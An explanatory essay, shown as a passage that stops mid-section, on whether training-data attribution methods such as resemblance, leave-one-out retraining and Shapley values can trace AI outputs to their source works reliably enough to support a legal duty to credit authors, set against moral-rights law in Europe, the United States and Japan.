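# Can AI outputs be traced to the training works that shaped them, reliably enough for a legal duty to credit authors?

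## How models learn from works, and the author's right to be named

Training-data attribution is a family of methods for estimating which items in an AI model's training data affected a particular output, and by how much. These items may be novels, news articles, photographs, songs or computer code, and most have human authors. In many countries, an author has a personal right to be named as the author of a work, separate from any right to be paid for it. Some legal scholars now propose a similar duty for AI companies to credit the people whose works shaped an output. Such a duty could work only if someone can trace an output to those works accurately enough for a court or regulator to rely on the result.

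In law, "attribution" means crediting authors for their own work, while in computer science it means estimating cause and effect inside a model. A duty to credit authors for their influence on AI outputs would have to use such estimates to decide who gets credit.

### How training changes a model

A generative model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a paragraph or a picture. Its behavior depends on adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called parameters or weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how developers set these numbers. They start at random, so the model at first produces nonsense. The developers' training program then gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error.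 It repeats this over millions or billions of examples.

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The Office uses the example of a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Given only "There are few", an untrained model has no basis for favoring any word. The program compares the model's predictions with the word Jane Austen wrote and adjusts the parameters to make "people" a little more likely. It does the same for each later word in the passage. It may later reach a sentence by Lemony Snicket, "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", and adjust the same parameters to make "sights" more likely. Training produces a single set of numbers shaped by both sentences and everything else in the collection.

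The size and direction of each nudge come from the gradient. For one parameter, the gradient is a slope: how fast the error rises or falls as that parameter changes. For the whole model it is the list of all these slopes. In its simplest form the rule for each step is

new parameters = old parameters − η × average gradient over the batch

where η is a small number that sets the length of the step, and a batch is a random handful of training examples. Commercial developers use refinements of this rule, but the principle is the same.

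Because of this rule, nobody can simply look up where an output came from. The program averages the gradients over a batch, so one work's effect is merged with those of the other works before it reaches the parameters. The program then normally discards the gradient, leaving no record of which work caused which change. The developer of Stable Diffusion, an image model, told the Copyright Office that it had trained on two billion pairs of images and captions. For a model with one billion parameters, at two bytes per number, logging every pair's gradient would take about four billion gigabytes for one pass through a collection that size. Even that log would not show how the model would have turned out without a particular work. Each gradient depends on the parameters at the time, and therefore on everything the model has already seen, so removing one work would also change all the later gradients.

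Diffusion models, a type of image model, go through the same training cycle with a different task. The training program adds random noise to a captioned picture, and the model predicts that noise. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference between the predicted noise and the noise it added. After enough training, the model can start from pure noise and a caption and remove noise step by step until a new picture appears. It does not look up a stored photograph to do this, although its parameters may hold enough detail to reproduce one.

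That last possibility is called memorization, which means that a model stores a training work in a form it can reproduce nearly word for word or pixel for pixel. In comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, Google maintained that a model contains no copy of its training data, while music publishers pointed to 500 instances in which a request for the lyrics of a well-known song had produced a nearly identical text. To reconcile the two positions, the Office drew on the legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann. In their account, the patterns a model learns range from very abstract to very specific, and a specific enough pattern is the memorized work. Meta cited a study that found about one percent memorization in one language model, but the Office thought this might still be a lot given the size of the collections.

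Steps before and after the main training run also affect whether an author can be identified. Developers clean the text they collect, which sometimes removes the name of the author or owner. Meta, in defending a lawsuit, described this as a standard procedure that improves performance. Even a perfect trace could therefore lead to a file with no name on it. Developers may also include favored sources several times, which gives those works more chances to change the model's parameters. Training also rarely happens all at once. After Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models, Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further on other data, so a product's training data may be spread over several companies.

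### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Disputes over AI and authorship tend to run together four questions:

1. Was the work in the training data?
2. Does the output resemble the work?
3. Did the work affect the output?
4. Does the law treat the output, or the model itself, as a copy of the work?

Each needs its own kind of evidence. Records, which the company usually holds, can show whether a work was in the training data. A viewer, or a program that compares texts and images, can judge resemblance without access to the model. Influence is a claim about cause, and nobody can see it by looking at the output. The legal question has its own tests. In the United States, a plaintiff must show "substantial similarity", which means that two works are so alike in their protected elements that one infringes the other. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Human-Centric Framework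 for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that courts do not find this easy to determine.

Influence and resemblance do not always go together. Two photographers who stand at the same spot in front of the Eiffel Tower will take similar pictures even if neither has seen the other's, and a model's output can closely resemble a photograph that the model was not trained on. Influence without resemblance is probably far more common. An image model may have learned how a horse's legs bend from thousands of pictures of horses, and the horse it draws may look like none of them.

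In November 2025, the High Court of Justice ruled in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), a British case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against the company behind Stable Diffusion. According to the summary in Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge noted evidence that Stability had used Getty's works in training, probably in the United States. The judge also accepted, in a passage that the law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes, that the weights "are altered during training by exposure to Copyright Works". Getty still lost its claim that the model was an infringing copy, because the finished model did not store the pictures. The two sides had agreed on that technical point, so the ruling is weak evidence about models that do memorize. The claim also concerned the model as a whole, so the court did not have to decide which Getty photograph had affected which generated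 picture, a question that a duty to credit authors would raise.

Wührl and colleagues note that a work can also reach an output without training, when the system fetches a document in response to a user's question and adds it to the model's input. The company can then keep a list of what the system fetched. Tracing is harder when a work affects the output only through the model's parameters, which is the problem training-data attribution tries to solve.

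### The author's right to be named

Copyright gives authors economic rights, such as control over copying, which they can sell or license. Moral rights (from the French *droit moral*) are separate, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors, Attribution, and Integrity* (2019) defines them as noneconomic rights that are personal to an author. The right of attribution is the right to be credited as the author of one's work. The right of integrity is the right to prevent distortions of the work that would harm one's honor or reputation. *An Artist's Reflection on Visual Artists' Rights (Sec. 106A)* (Gilliland, 2026) describes the kind of treatment that the right of integrity is meant to prevent. An Alexander Calder mobile at the Pittsburgh airport was painted green and gold, the county's colors, and later pink, and at one stage it could no longer move.

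Both rights appear in Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. An author has the right "to claim authorship of the work" and to object to prejudicial changes, and keeps both rights even after selling the economic rights. After the author's death, they generally last at least as long as the economic rights. The treaty leaves remedies to the law of the country where the author seeks protection. Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns the Output?*, point out that TRIPS, the trade agreement that sets minimum standards for intellectual property, excludes Article 6bis. Countries have therefore had considerable freedom to decide how much force to give the right to be named.

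France and Germany strongly protect the right to be named. French law attaches the right to the author's person and makes it perpetual, and the author cannot sign it away. Wührl and colleagues mention that French authors can also withdraw a work after changing their minds. Section 13 of the German Copyright Act gives authors a right to recognition of their authorship and lets them decide whether a work carries a name, and which name. The German right ends with the copyright, seventy years after the author's death.

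The United States joined the Berne Convention only in 1989 and has done much less to protect the right to be named. In *Copyright Office Releases Moral Rights Report* (2019), Karyn Temple, then Register of Copyrights, called American protection a "patchwork" of federal law, state law and private arrangements. The one explicit federal right dates from the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 and is narrow. Gilliland explains that it covers only paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and exhibition photographs, in single copies or signed and numbered editions of 200 or fewer. It excludes films, posters, maps, periodicals, electronic publications, works made for hire and reproductions of qualifying works. Artists may waive the right, and few have gone to court over it. Almost nothing in a training set would qualify, because novels and news articles aren't covered and a digital photograph of a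 painting is a reproduction.

In the United States, plaintiffs suing AI companies have used a federal rule on copyright management information as a substitute for a right of attribution. The rule forbids removing this information, which includes the author's name, in certain circumstances. According to Mezzi and colleagues, plaintiffs must show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would encourage or conceal an infringement. This is hard to show when automated cleaning removed the name. Even a successful claim would concern what the company did to its copy of the work before training, and would not put the author's name on the model's outputs.

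Authors value credit for reasons beyond its legal force. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 20 designers, writers and programmers, cites research in which creative workers were willing to give up some payment in return for attribution.

### Why the right covers a work and not a style

Everywhere, the right of attribution belongs to a particular author for a particular work. A novelist can insist on being named as the author of her own novel, but she has no right to be named on someone else's because that writer read hers and learned from it. Copyright as a whole has the same limit. Under the WIPO Copyright Treaty (1996), protection "extends to expressions and not to ideas, procedures, methods of operation", and a style of painting or writing is generally closer to a method than to an expression. The law leaves style free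 so that later artists can work in it.

Generative models make this rule harder to sustain because they can imitate a style within seconds and at any volume. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) discusses the problem. The Office took artists' concerns seriously but, according to the Library of Congress (2024), did not recommend including style in a federal law on digital replicas, which are realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance. Krabacher (2025), a lawyer who summarized the report, adds that the Office saw only a limited role for existing copyright law here.

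So the current moral right of attribution would apply to an AI output mainly when the output contains a recognizable part of a work or counts as an adaptation of one. Mezzi and colleagues observe that national laws commonly extend the right to adaptations. Most outputs probably meet neither condition, so a duty to credit authors whose works shaped them would be new.

### Why a duty to name authors depends on influence

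Article 10 of the Berne Convention already requires anyone who lawfully quotes a work to mention the source, and the author's name if it appears there. This duty is easy to obey because a person who quotes knows where the quotation came from. An AI company does not know which works its model's outputs came from, so it has to choose some other basis for deciding whom to name.

A credit meant to acknowledge the works behind a particular output has to depend on the third question, whether the work affected that output. Crediting every work in the training data would produce the same list, perhaps millions of names long, for every poem and picture, and a reader would learn nothing from it about the one at hand. Resemblance would give shorter lists, but they would include some people who had no part in the output and omit others whose works the model did draw on. If the company named authors only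 where the law finds a copy, the duty would add little to ordinary copyright.

The wording of a credit also matters. Saying that a model "learned from the works of" a certain painter is source attribution, which identifies whose works the model learned from without claiming that they made the output. Naming the painter as the output's author would be misattribution, which means crediting someone with a work they did not make. In the United States, *17 U.S.C. §106A* already lets visual artists prevent the use of their names on works of visual art they did not create. Authors can be harmed by a wrong credit as well as by the lack of a credit they are due.

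Suppose an illustrator claims that her drawings influenced a generated picture enough for the company to name her. Whoever judges the claim must first establish what sort of credit the duty requires, and for which outputs. The judge then needs a definition of influence precise enough to test, since "the drawings shaped the picture" can mean several things. Somebody with access to the model and its training data must calculate how much each candidate work contributed, and the judge needs to know how accurate such scores have been when the right answer was known. If the picture reproduces one of the drawings, a direct comparison may settle most of the matter. If it shares only her style, the evidence has to show that the style came from her drawings and not from the many other artists who draw in a similar way. Finally, the judge must decide how large a contribution requires credit, and what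 to do when ten thousand works each made a tiny one.

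## What a legal duty to name sources would ask for

The weakest legal duty to name sources would require an AI company to publish a summary of its training data and leave authors to check it for their own work. A stronger version would require a label on each model naming its main sources. A still stronger one would require every output to credit the works behind it, and the most ambitious would require payments to be divided among authors according to their influence. Lawmakers have so far stayed close to the weakest version, which a company can comply with using its own records. But authors often complain about particular outputs, and a law can address those complaints only if someone traces which works influenced those outputs.

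### Four duties and the accuracy each one needs

The European Union already imposes the weakest duty. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Mezzi and colleagues note that this covers all training content, copyrighted or not. They expect the summary to help authors detect infringements, for instance by listing a website full of pirated copies. A provider can write the summary without studying its model. If the summary omits a website, an author loses a clue to possible infringement, but nobody is falsely credited.

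A model label needs finer records, because the company must know who made each item and how much of the collection each author supplied. A careful company could keep such records, provided the law defines how to measure each author's share. Suppose a collection holds ten novels of 100,000 words each by one writer, and a million forum posts of 50 words each. The novelist supplied about 0.001 percent of the collection by number of items, but about 2 percent by number of words. If the company includes repeated copies of favored sources, the shares change again.

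Accounts of this kind don't help a company credit authors on each output, because every output comes from a model trained on the same collection. The company has to estimate which works affected a particular output, and it can miss an author whose work mattered or name one whose work did not. A missed author is no worse off than under present law, but a wrongly named one may have her name attached to a poem she considers stupid or offensive. A legislature might therefore reasonably require that few authors be wrongly named, even if many are missed.

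Paying authors by influence requires estimating their shares as well as naming them, but a company would pay for thousands of outputs at once, so random errors would partly cancel. If the estimate of an author's share is typically off by 5 percentage points on one output, and the errors are independent, the average over N outputs is off by about 5/√N points. For 10,000 outputs that is 0.05 points. Averaging does not reduce systematic errors, so a method that always favors famous authors by 2 points will still do so after a million outputs. A method whose errors are mostly random could therefore be good enough for royalties but too unreliable for credits. The reverse is possible if a method finds the right names but misjudges their shares.

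Authors can also be paid without tracing. Brando (2025), in *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, a briefing for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, suggests either paying royalties from a common pool for every work in the dataset or weighting compensation by each work's estimated contribution. Only the weighted scheme depends on influence scores. Open Future, in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), proposes collective payment tied to training, arguing that individual licenses cannot cover most of the content that models learn from. SAA, which represents European collecting societies for audiovisual authors, describes a 2024 license between its French member SACD and Genario, an AI service for scriptwriters. The authors receive a percentage of the operator's revenue and keep their moral rights, so the license does not settle the question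 of credit.

### Geddes's proposal for an AI-specific right

Katrina Geddes, a law professor at Ohio State University, sets out a detailed American proposal in *The New Art Forgers* (2026). She is responding to a judge and a Copyright Office report that treated AI outputs as harming authors by competing with the originals, even when the outputs copy no protected expression. Geddes fears that this reasoning would also restrict human creativity, and she proposes credit as an alternative. She argues that credited artists keep the reputation their work has earned, and that some viewers will buy or commission the artists' own work. Part of her evidence is that readers bought almost a third of some 80 million copies of *The Lord of the Rings* between 2001 and 2003, when the films came out. But a film with the same title as a book advertises that one book, so the figure is weak evidence of what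 a name in a picture's metadata would do.

Geddes separates misattribution from non-attribution, which occurs when an output draws on an artist's work without credit. Under American law, an artist can already sue over misattribution for passing off, false endorsement or false advertising. The law offers almost no remedy for non-attribution, whether the output carries the user's name or no name. An artist may well object to both, and want credit as a source but not as the author. Geddes addresses both objections in a draft notice for a model that a developer had trained only on the illustrator Kim Jung Gi's drawings. The notice states that the model learned from his works and that he did not endorse the result.

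Her remedy is a statute requiring AI developers to disclose copyrighted training data in metadata, the descriptive information attached to a file. She attaches this disclosure to the model in some passages and to each output in others, and takes most of the details from the European summary duty. The difference hardly matters for a model built on one artist's drawings, because the same name is right for the model and for every picture it makes. It matters a great deal for a model trained on billions of works, because only a disclosure about an output requires tracing.

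Geddes rejects a general duty to credit every influence. She imagines a human assistant who paints in an illustrator's style after years of absorbing it, and she finds the case for compulsory credit less persuasive there than with a machine. Under such a duty, anyone who paints a sleeping woman might have to credit Manet, Titian and Giorgione. Attribution would become "a search for causation", which she doubts judges could carry out.

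Yet credit on AI outputs would require a search for causation. The best reason to treat models differently is probably that people can experiment on them. A company can, at least in principle, train a model again without certain works and see what changes, which nobody can do with a painter. Geddes's objection to a general duty is therefore somewhat weaker for AI, but only if such experiments, or cheaper substitutes, give reliable answers.

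To keep the list of names short, Geddes considers requiring developers to disclose a copyright owner only if that owner's work made up over 50 percent of the training data. She compares this to the rules of the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, which credit the first writer of an original screenplay for contributing more than 33 percent of the final shooting script. But the Guild's percentage is a share of the finished work, while hers is a share of the training data. At most one owner can pass 50 percent, and for a collection like the two billion captioned images behind Stable Diffusion, that owner would need more than a billion of them. The rule would apply to few models other than those built on one artist's work or one publisher's archive.

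Geddes herself raises the main objection to the threshold. She asked Anthropic's model Claude about contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, and got a summary that did not mention Nissenbaum. Any one researcher's writings are a tiny fraction of such a model's training data, yet Geddes considers the answer "entirely reliant" on Nissenbaum's. She concludes that attribution at the level of outputs is better.

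Her conclusion seems right, but the example doesn't support it well. Many other scholars have explained contextual integrity, and a model trained without Nissenbaum's texts might give much the same answer. If so, Nissenbaum's texts had little effect on the output, even though the idea is hers and any academic would be expected to cite her. Establishing that she deserves the credit requires knowing the history of the field more than tracing the training data.

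### Objections to a duty, and the replies

The Supreme Court's 2003 decision in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* is the main American authority against a broad duty. Fox had let the copyright in a television series about the Second World War lapse. Dastar edited the series, repackaged it and sold it as its own product without mentioning Fox. Fox sued under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which forbids a "false designation of origin". The Court held that the origin of goods means the producer of the physical tapes, not whoever created their content. Otherwise, it reasoned, trademark law could restrict the copying of works whose copyright had expired.

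The Court also doubted that anyone could say where the credits should stop. A seller of the film *Carmen Jones* might have to name MGM, then Oscar Hammerstein II for the musical, Bizet for the opera behind the musical and Mérimée for the story behind the opera. Justice Scalia declined to require a "search for the source of the Nile and all its tributaries". The seller could also be sued either for leaving out a creator or for implying a creator's approval by naming them. In a 1948 case of the second kind, Shostakovich and other composers objected to a film about Soviet espionage that used their public-domain music and their names, because audiences might take the credit as consent.

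*Dastar* interprets a statute, so Congress can change the law, and Geddes would leave the decision standing and legislate only for AI. When the source is known, a notice that names it and denies any endorsement largely solves the problem of implied approval. Tracing every contributor is harder. *Carmen Jones* had four candidates for credit, all easy to identify, whereas an AI output may have thousands. Even in simpler disputes before *Dastar*, federal appeals courts disagreed about how much a defendant had to copy before omitting the plaintiff's name became unlawful. The Second Circuit accepted substantial similarity, while the Ninth Circuit required copying of practically the whole work.

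Long lists also make each credit less valuable. Most open-source software licenses require anyone who redistributes code to credit its authors, and Geddes cites the lawyer Kate Downing on credits that run to tens of thousands of pages. Some companies pass on a project's entire source code to avoid compiling the list, and employers now look elsewhere for evidence of a programmer's skill. Software could partly solve this by searching metadata on an author's behalf, even when the list is too long to read. That would help an author who wants to know where her work was used, but would do little for one who hopes viewers will notice her name. Metadata is also easy to remove.

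The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts accept compulsory disclosures in commerce that are "reasonably related to the State's interest in preventing deception of consumers". Geddes thinks a ban on selling a model's pictures as an artist's authentic work would pass this test, but she expects more difficult questions as training sets grow and the "originators" of an output become harder to identify. A rule meant to prevent deception is hard to defend if it makes companies print wrong names. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report the result of a specified test ("these works received the highest influence scores") instead of stating as fact that certain authors shaped the output.

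Powerful rightsholders might also use the duty to frighten people away from making similar work. To prevent this, Geddes proposes limits she designed for trademark claims, which would suit an AI statute equally well. A successful plaintiff would get a corrected label, but not statutory damages, the defendant's profits or an order against copying. Plaintiffs would have to show that the false credit was likely to influence buyers, and courts could make the loser pay the winner's legal fees. These limits would remove most of the financial incentive for abusive suits. Geddes also discusses confining claims to false statements, which would permit leaving out credit altogether. That limit could not apply to her AI-specific right, whose purpose is to make silence about training data unlawful.

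Even perfectly accurate credit would leave some complaints unresolved. Geddes concedes that it could not have stopped the flood of pictures imitating Studio Ghibli in 2025, since most viewers already knew whose style they were looking at.

### Moral rights and data mining in Europe

European authors start from a stronger position, at least formally. A 2019 directive allows people to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if they have lawful access to those works. One exception serves research organizations and cultural institutions, and another is open to everyone, including AI companies, unless the rightsholder has opted out. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, reads these exceptions as covering some training operations but not every stage of a model's life cycle (ECS, 2025).

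Mezzi and colleagues argue that even a wide exception would not remove the right to be named, because the directive deals only with economic rights and leaves moral rights to the member states. A company might therefore be allowed to copy a novel for training but still infringe the novelist's right of attribution, unless the national exception expressly covers moral rights. They rely on Maciej Szpunar, who advised the EU's Court of Justice as Advocate General in *Pelham*, a case about music sampling. He wrote that moral rights "may legitimately preclude the use of that work" even where an exception applies, and he took the same view in *Spiegel Online*. Similarly, according to Euroconsumers (2026), Italy's AI law of September 2025 permits data mining by AI systems "without prejudice to the provisions of the Berne Convention", and the Convention includes the right to claim authorship.

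This is a good argument that the exceptions leave the right to be named intact, but it does not expand that right. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, and the passage from *Pelham* singles out integrity rather than attribution. Sampling also plays part of someone's recording to the listener, so it is closer to an output that reproduces a page of a novel than to one that the novel merely influenced. The right also varies by country. Demetriades (2026), in *Verifying Human Works*, a master's thesis at Lund University, finds that the French right of attribution applies more widely than the Swedish one.

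Brando, who approaches the problem as an engineer, told the Parliament's committee in July 2025 that current models offered "no reliable mechanism to quantify or trace this influence". He considered influence functions, which are formulas for estimating how much a training item changed a model, still a proof of concept and not ready for large models. He warned that without tracing, authors would struggle to show that an output derived from their work, and payment would have to rest on aggregate estimates. But he thinks the problem is solvable and wants developers to build influence scoring into their systems and open it to outside audit.

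The briefing gives Brando's views, not the Parliament's, and surveys published methods without testing any. He also recommends that attribution become "a statistical measure of influence" instead of a yes-or-no matter. That would suit payment, which can follow a sliding scale. But a name either appears on an output or does not, so somebody would still have to set the minimum score for a credit.

### What governments had adopted or proposed by late 2026

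As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have adopted or formally proposed a duty to credit authors on individual AI outputs. The closest proposals concern access to training records.

The TRAIN Act, a bill before both houses of the US Congress, would let copyright holders see training records to find out whether a company had used their work (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*). Nathaniel Moran, one of its House sponsors, has spoken of encouraging technologies that reward "proper attribution", but the bill as Giella describes it only provides access to records. A Congressional Research Service report in November 2026 concluded that federal copyright law applies to AI through existing doctrine, not through legislation written for it. California's A.B. 412 would make developers identify and disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. Writing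 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) objects in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* that this information "often does not exist". A credit on each output would require the same information about authorship, plus an estimate of how much each work influenced that output.

In March 2026, the European Parliament called for new rules to protect creative works from AI training, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). The European Commission then opened a copyright consultation to explore possible future measures, with responses due by November 3, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The headings on generative AI in the Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better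 copyright environment* cover licensing, enforcement and imitations of performers. Even Creative Commons, whose public licenses nearly all require credit to the author, did not ask for credit on outputs. Its list of points for the consultation, *Key Issues* (2026), puts "attribution" in quotation marks under transparency and asks for better ways to carry out the AI Act's summary duty.

Japan has come closest. Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026) reported that the government adopted a code of principles for generative AI businesses on August 25, 2026. The code is voluntary, but businesses that accept it disclose an outline of their training data and methods. According to LexBlog's *Japan's Cabinet Office Seeking Public Comment on a Draft Principles Code* (2025), the draft let rightsholders ask whether particular web addresses were in the training data,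 and let users ask whether online content similar to an output had informed that output. The draft drew more than 2,000 responses, and Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Principle Code for Generative AI Part 2* found broad support for transparency but sharp disagreement about how to provide it.

Unlike the American and European measures, the Japanese draft lets users ask about a particular output. But a company could probably answer by searching its training data for similar pages. Such a search can show that the data included a work resembling the output, but not whether the work affected the output. The user also has to ask first, and the company's answer does not put an author's name on the output.

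## Deciding what it means for a work to have shaped an output

An illustrator who wants credit for a generated picture may be claiming that it looks like her drawings, that the model would not have made it without them, or that they helped make the model good at drawing. Testing each claim requires a different calculation, and the results can identify different artists. If a statute only requires companies to credit "works that influenced the output", the companies will choose the definition themselves.

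### Resemblance

Resemblance is the easiest to measure. A program converts the output and each training work into lists of numbers that represent their content, then scores how close the lists are.

*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well resemblance tracks influence in music. The researchers trained a model on 28,000 transcribed excerpts of pop songs, retrained it with random subsets left out, and recorded how the probability of 500 generated pieces changed. The rank correlations between those changes and the scores from three measures of musical similarity were 0.014, 0.016 and 0.068, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two methods that estimate influence from gradients did much better, at 0.366 and 0.410, but were still far from perfect.

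The few training pieces with the highest estimated influence sounded more like the outputs, both to software and to human listeners. But Deng and colleagues also found "hidden influencers", pieces that sounded unlike an output but made it more likely. Other pieces sounded similar to an output but appeared to make it less likely, and a company that assigned credit by resemblance would credit the musicians who made them.

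### Removing one work, or a group of works

Counterfactual influence is how much an output would change if a work had been absent from training. A retrained model will almost never produce exactly the same picture or paragraph again, so researchers compare probabilities instead. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, define the value of a set of works S for a given output as

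v(S) = log₂ (probability of the output after training on S ÷ probability of the output under a baseline model)

The baseline model is trained on none of the disputed works, for example only on public-domain material. A value of 1 means the works in S make the output twice as likely, and a value of 2 means four times as likely.

Leave-one-out influence is the value lost when one work i is missing from the full set N:

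leave-one-out(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Group removal does the same for a whole set of works G, such as everything by one artist:

group effect(G) = v(N) − v(N without G)

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, used group removal to test whether resemblance can identify the artistic style that most influenced a generated picture. They trained a version of Stable Diffusion on 60 styles, then retrained it without each of 16 styles in turn to see which removal most worsened the model's fit to the picture. Choosing the most similar-looking style matched the retraining result for 33.8 percent of 320 pictures. Their own shortcut, which uses machine unlearning (adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data), matched it for 45.6 percent. Guessing would match about 6 percent, so both methods do better than chance, but both would name the wrong style more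 often than the right one.

Even full retraining leaves some uncertainty, because training involves chance and two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Wang and colleagues therefore average v over many runs, and they warn that scores for very small sources may still be noisy. If a single retraining changes the output, that is weak evidence that an author's work shaped it, because the output might have changed anyway.

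### When either of two works would have been enough

Suppose Ana and Ben have each drawn a fox with a lantern, and the drawings are nearly identical. A certain output has a value of 1 if the training data includes either drawing or both. Clara has drawn a similar fox. Her file had the wrong caption and didn't affect this output, but by chance her drawing resembles the output more than Ana's or Ben's does.

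If the company removes only Ana's drawing, the model still has Ben's, so the value stays at 1 and Ana's leave-one-out score is 1 − 1 = 0. Ben's score is 0 for the same reason. If the company removes both drawings, the value falls from 1 to 0, so their group effect is 1. The leave-one-out scores imply that neither drawing mattered, although together they account for the whole value.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint enterprise, avoids this result. Imagine adding the n works to the training set one at a time, and note how much each raises the value when it arrives. A work's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

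Shapley(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(works before i, plus i) − v(works before i)]

Three drawings can be added in six orders. Ana's comes before Ben's in three of them and adds 1 each time. In the other three it adds 0, so her Shapley value is 3/6, or one half. Ben's is also one half, and Clara's is 0.

| Definition | Ana | Ben | Clara | Whom the company would name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
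| Resemblance (invented scores) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Clara first |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| Group removal, Ana and Ben together | 1 jointly | 1 jointly | 0 | Ana and Ben, without dividing the credit |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 0 | Ana and Ben equally |

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) proves that the pattern holds for larger numbers. With m interchangeable items (m ≥ 2), any one of which is enough, every leave-one-out score is exactly 0 and every Shapley value is the total divided by m. Real training sets contain many duplicates, so this situation is common.

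*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) gives the usual argument for the Shapley value, that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. Under these conditions, a work that never adds anything gets nothing, works that always add the same amount get the same score, the scores sum to the total value, and scores for several outputs can be added together. The first three conditions are enough to determine the scores in the fox example without any averaging.

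But calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a model for every combination of owners, which means 16 models for four owners and more than a billion for thirty. Most of those models exist only for the calculation. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* argues that the retraining version therefore cannot assess a work's contribution to one specific trained model. An author seeking credit on an output needs to know the work's contribution to the specific model that produced it.

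It also doesn't account for who copied whom. If Ben had copied his fox from Ana's, each would still get half. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) describes a data seller who duplicates other people's works and collects half their value. If Ben submitted nine copies and the company scored every file separately, he would get nine tenths. Scoring owners instead of files would cut his share back to half in this example, unless he registered the copies under several names.

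Dividing Shapley values into percentage shares creates a further difficulty, because the shares always add up to 100 percent, even when the total influence is close to nothing. Wang and colleagues asked a model for a Coca-Cola logo and calculated shares for four other brands whose logos they had used in training. The shares came out nearly equal. The researchers regard this as reassuring, since no brand gets an undue payment. It would be a bad result under a duty to give credit, because the company would name four brands that have little to do with the picture. A rule about naming authors should therefore be based on the undivided values.

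### How the law treats redundant causes

Leave-one-out influence closely matches the but-for test, the ordinary legal test of factual cause, under which an act is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes such a test for copyright, in which an output infringes a work only if the model could not have generated it without that work in the training data. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so "could not" is too strict if taken literally, and a court would need to choose a cutoff.

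Their test also leaves Ana and Ben with no claim, since each one's drawing makes the other's unnecessary. Liang and Lu show that a coalition of creators can have a claim that none of its members has alone. Ana and Ben could succeed together, but either would get credit only if they sued together.

Courts faced the same problem in a 1920 Minnesota case, in which a fire started by a railroad's engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. If either fire would have done the damage alone, neither passes the but-for test. The court allowed the railroad to be held liable if its fire was a "substantial factor" in the damage. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, treats each of several acts as a cause if each alone would have produced the harm at that time. Legal philosophers use a more general test, called NESS, which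 counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Ana's drawing passes this test because it is sufficient by itself. Ben's also passes, but Clara's fails.

These tests would suit a few strong causes better than many weak ones. Suppose a model needs any 1,000 of 10,000 horse photographs to draw a convincing horse. Every leave-one-out score is 0. Every photograph passes the NESS test, since each belongs to some sufficient set of 1,000, and the company would have to print 10,000 names. The Shapley value gives each photographer one ten-thousandth of the credit. A "substantial factor" test could exclude them all, but only if someone decides what counts as substantial. Judges developed these rules mainly for physical harm, so a statute on credit should state which one applies.

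Redundancy also matters in existing copyright disputes, because a defendant who created a work independently has not infringed. An AI company might remove a plaintiff's picture from the model's training, show that the model still produces the disputed output, and argue that the picture did not cause it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) calls this reasoning "tempting but incorrect", because other copies of the picture, or works derived from it, may remain in the data.

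The group to remove should therefore include copies of an author's work as well as her own files. Works that discuss or build on hers are harder to decide about. In Geddes's example of Helen Nissenbaum, removing every text that explains her theory of privacy would probably change the model's answer. But those texts also contain other scholars' work, so removing a larger group reveals less about her own writing.

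### Why scores for single works do not add up

Scoring each of an author's works separately and adding the results can give the wrong total. In the fox example, the sum is 0 + 0 = 0, but the true group effect is 1. The sum can also be too high. If an output needs one drawing for the fox and another for the lantern, removing either one loses the whole value of 1. The two scores add up to 2, but removing both drawings still loses only 1.

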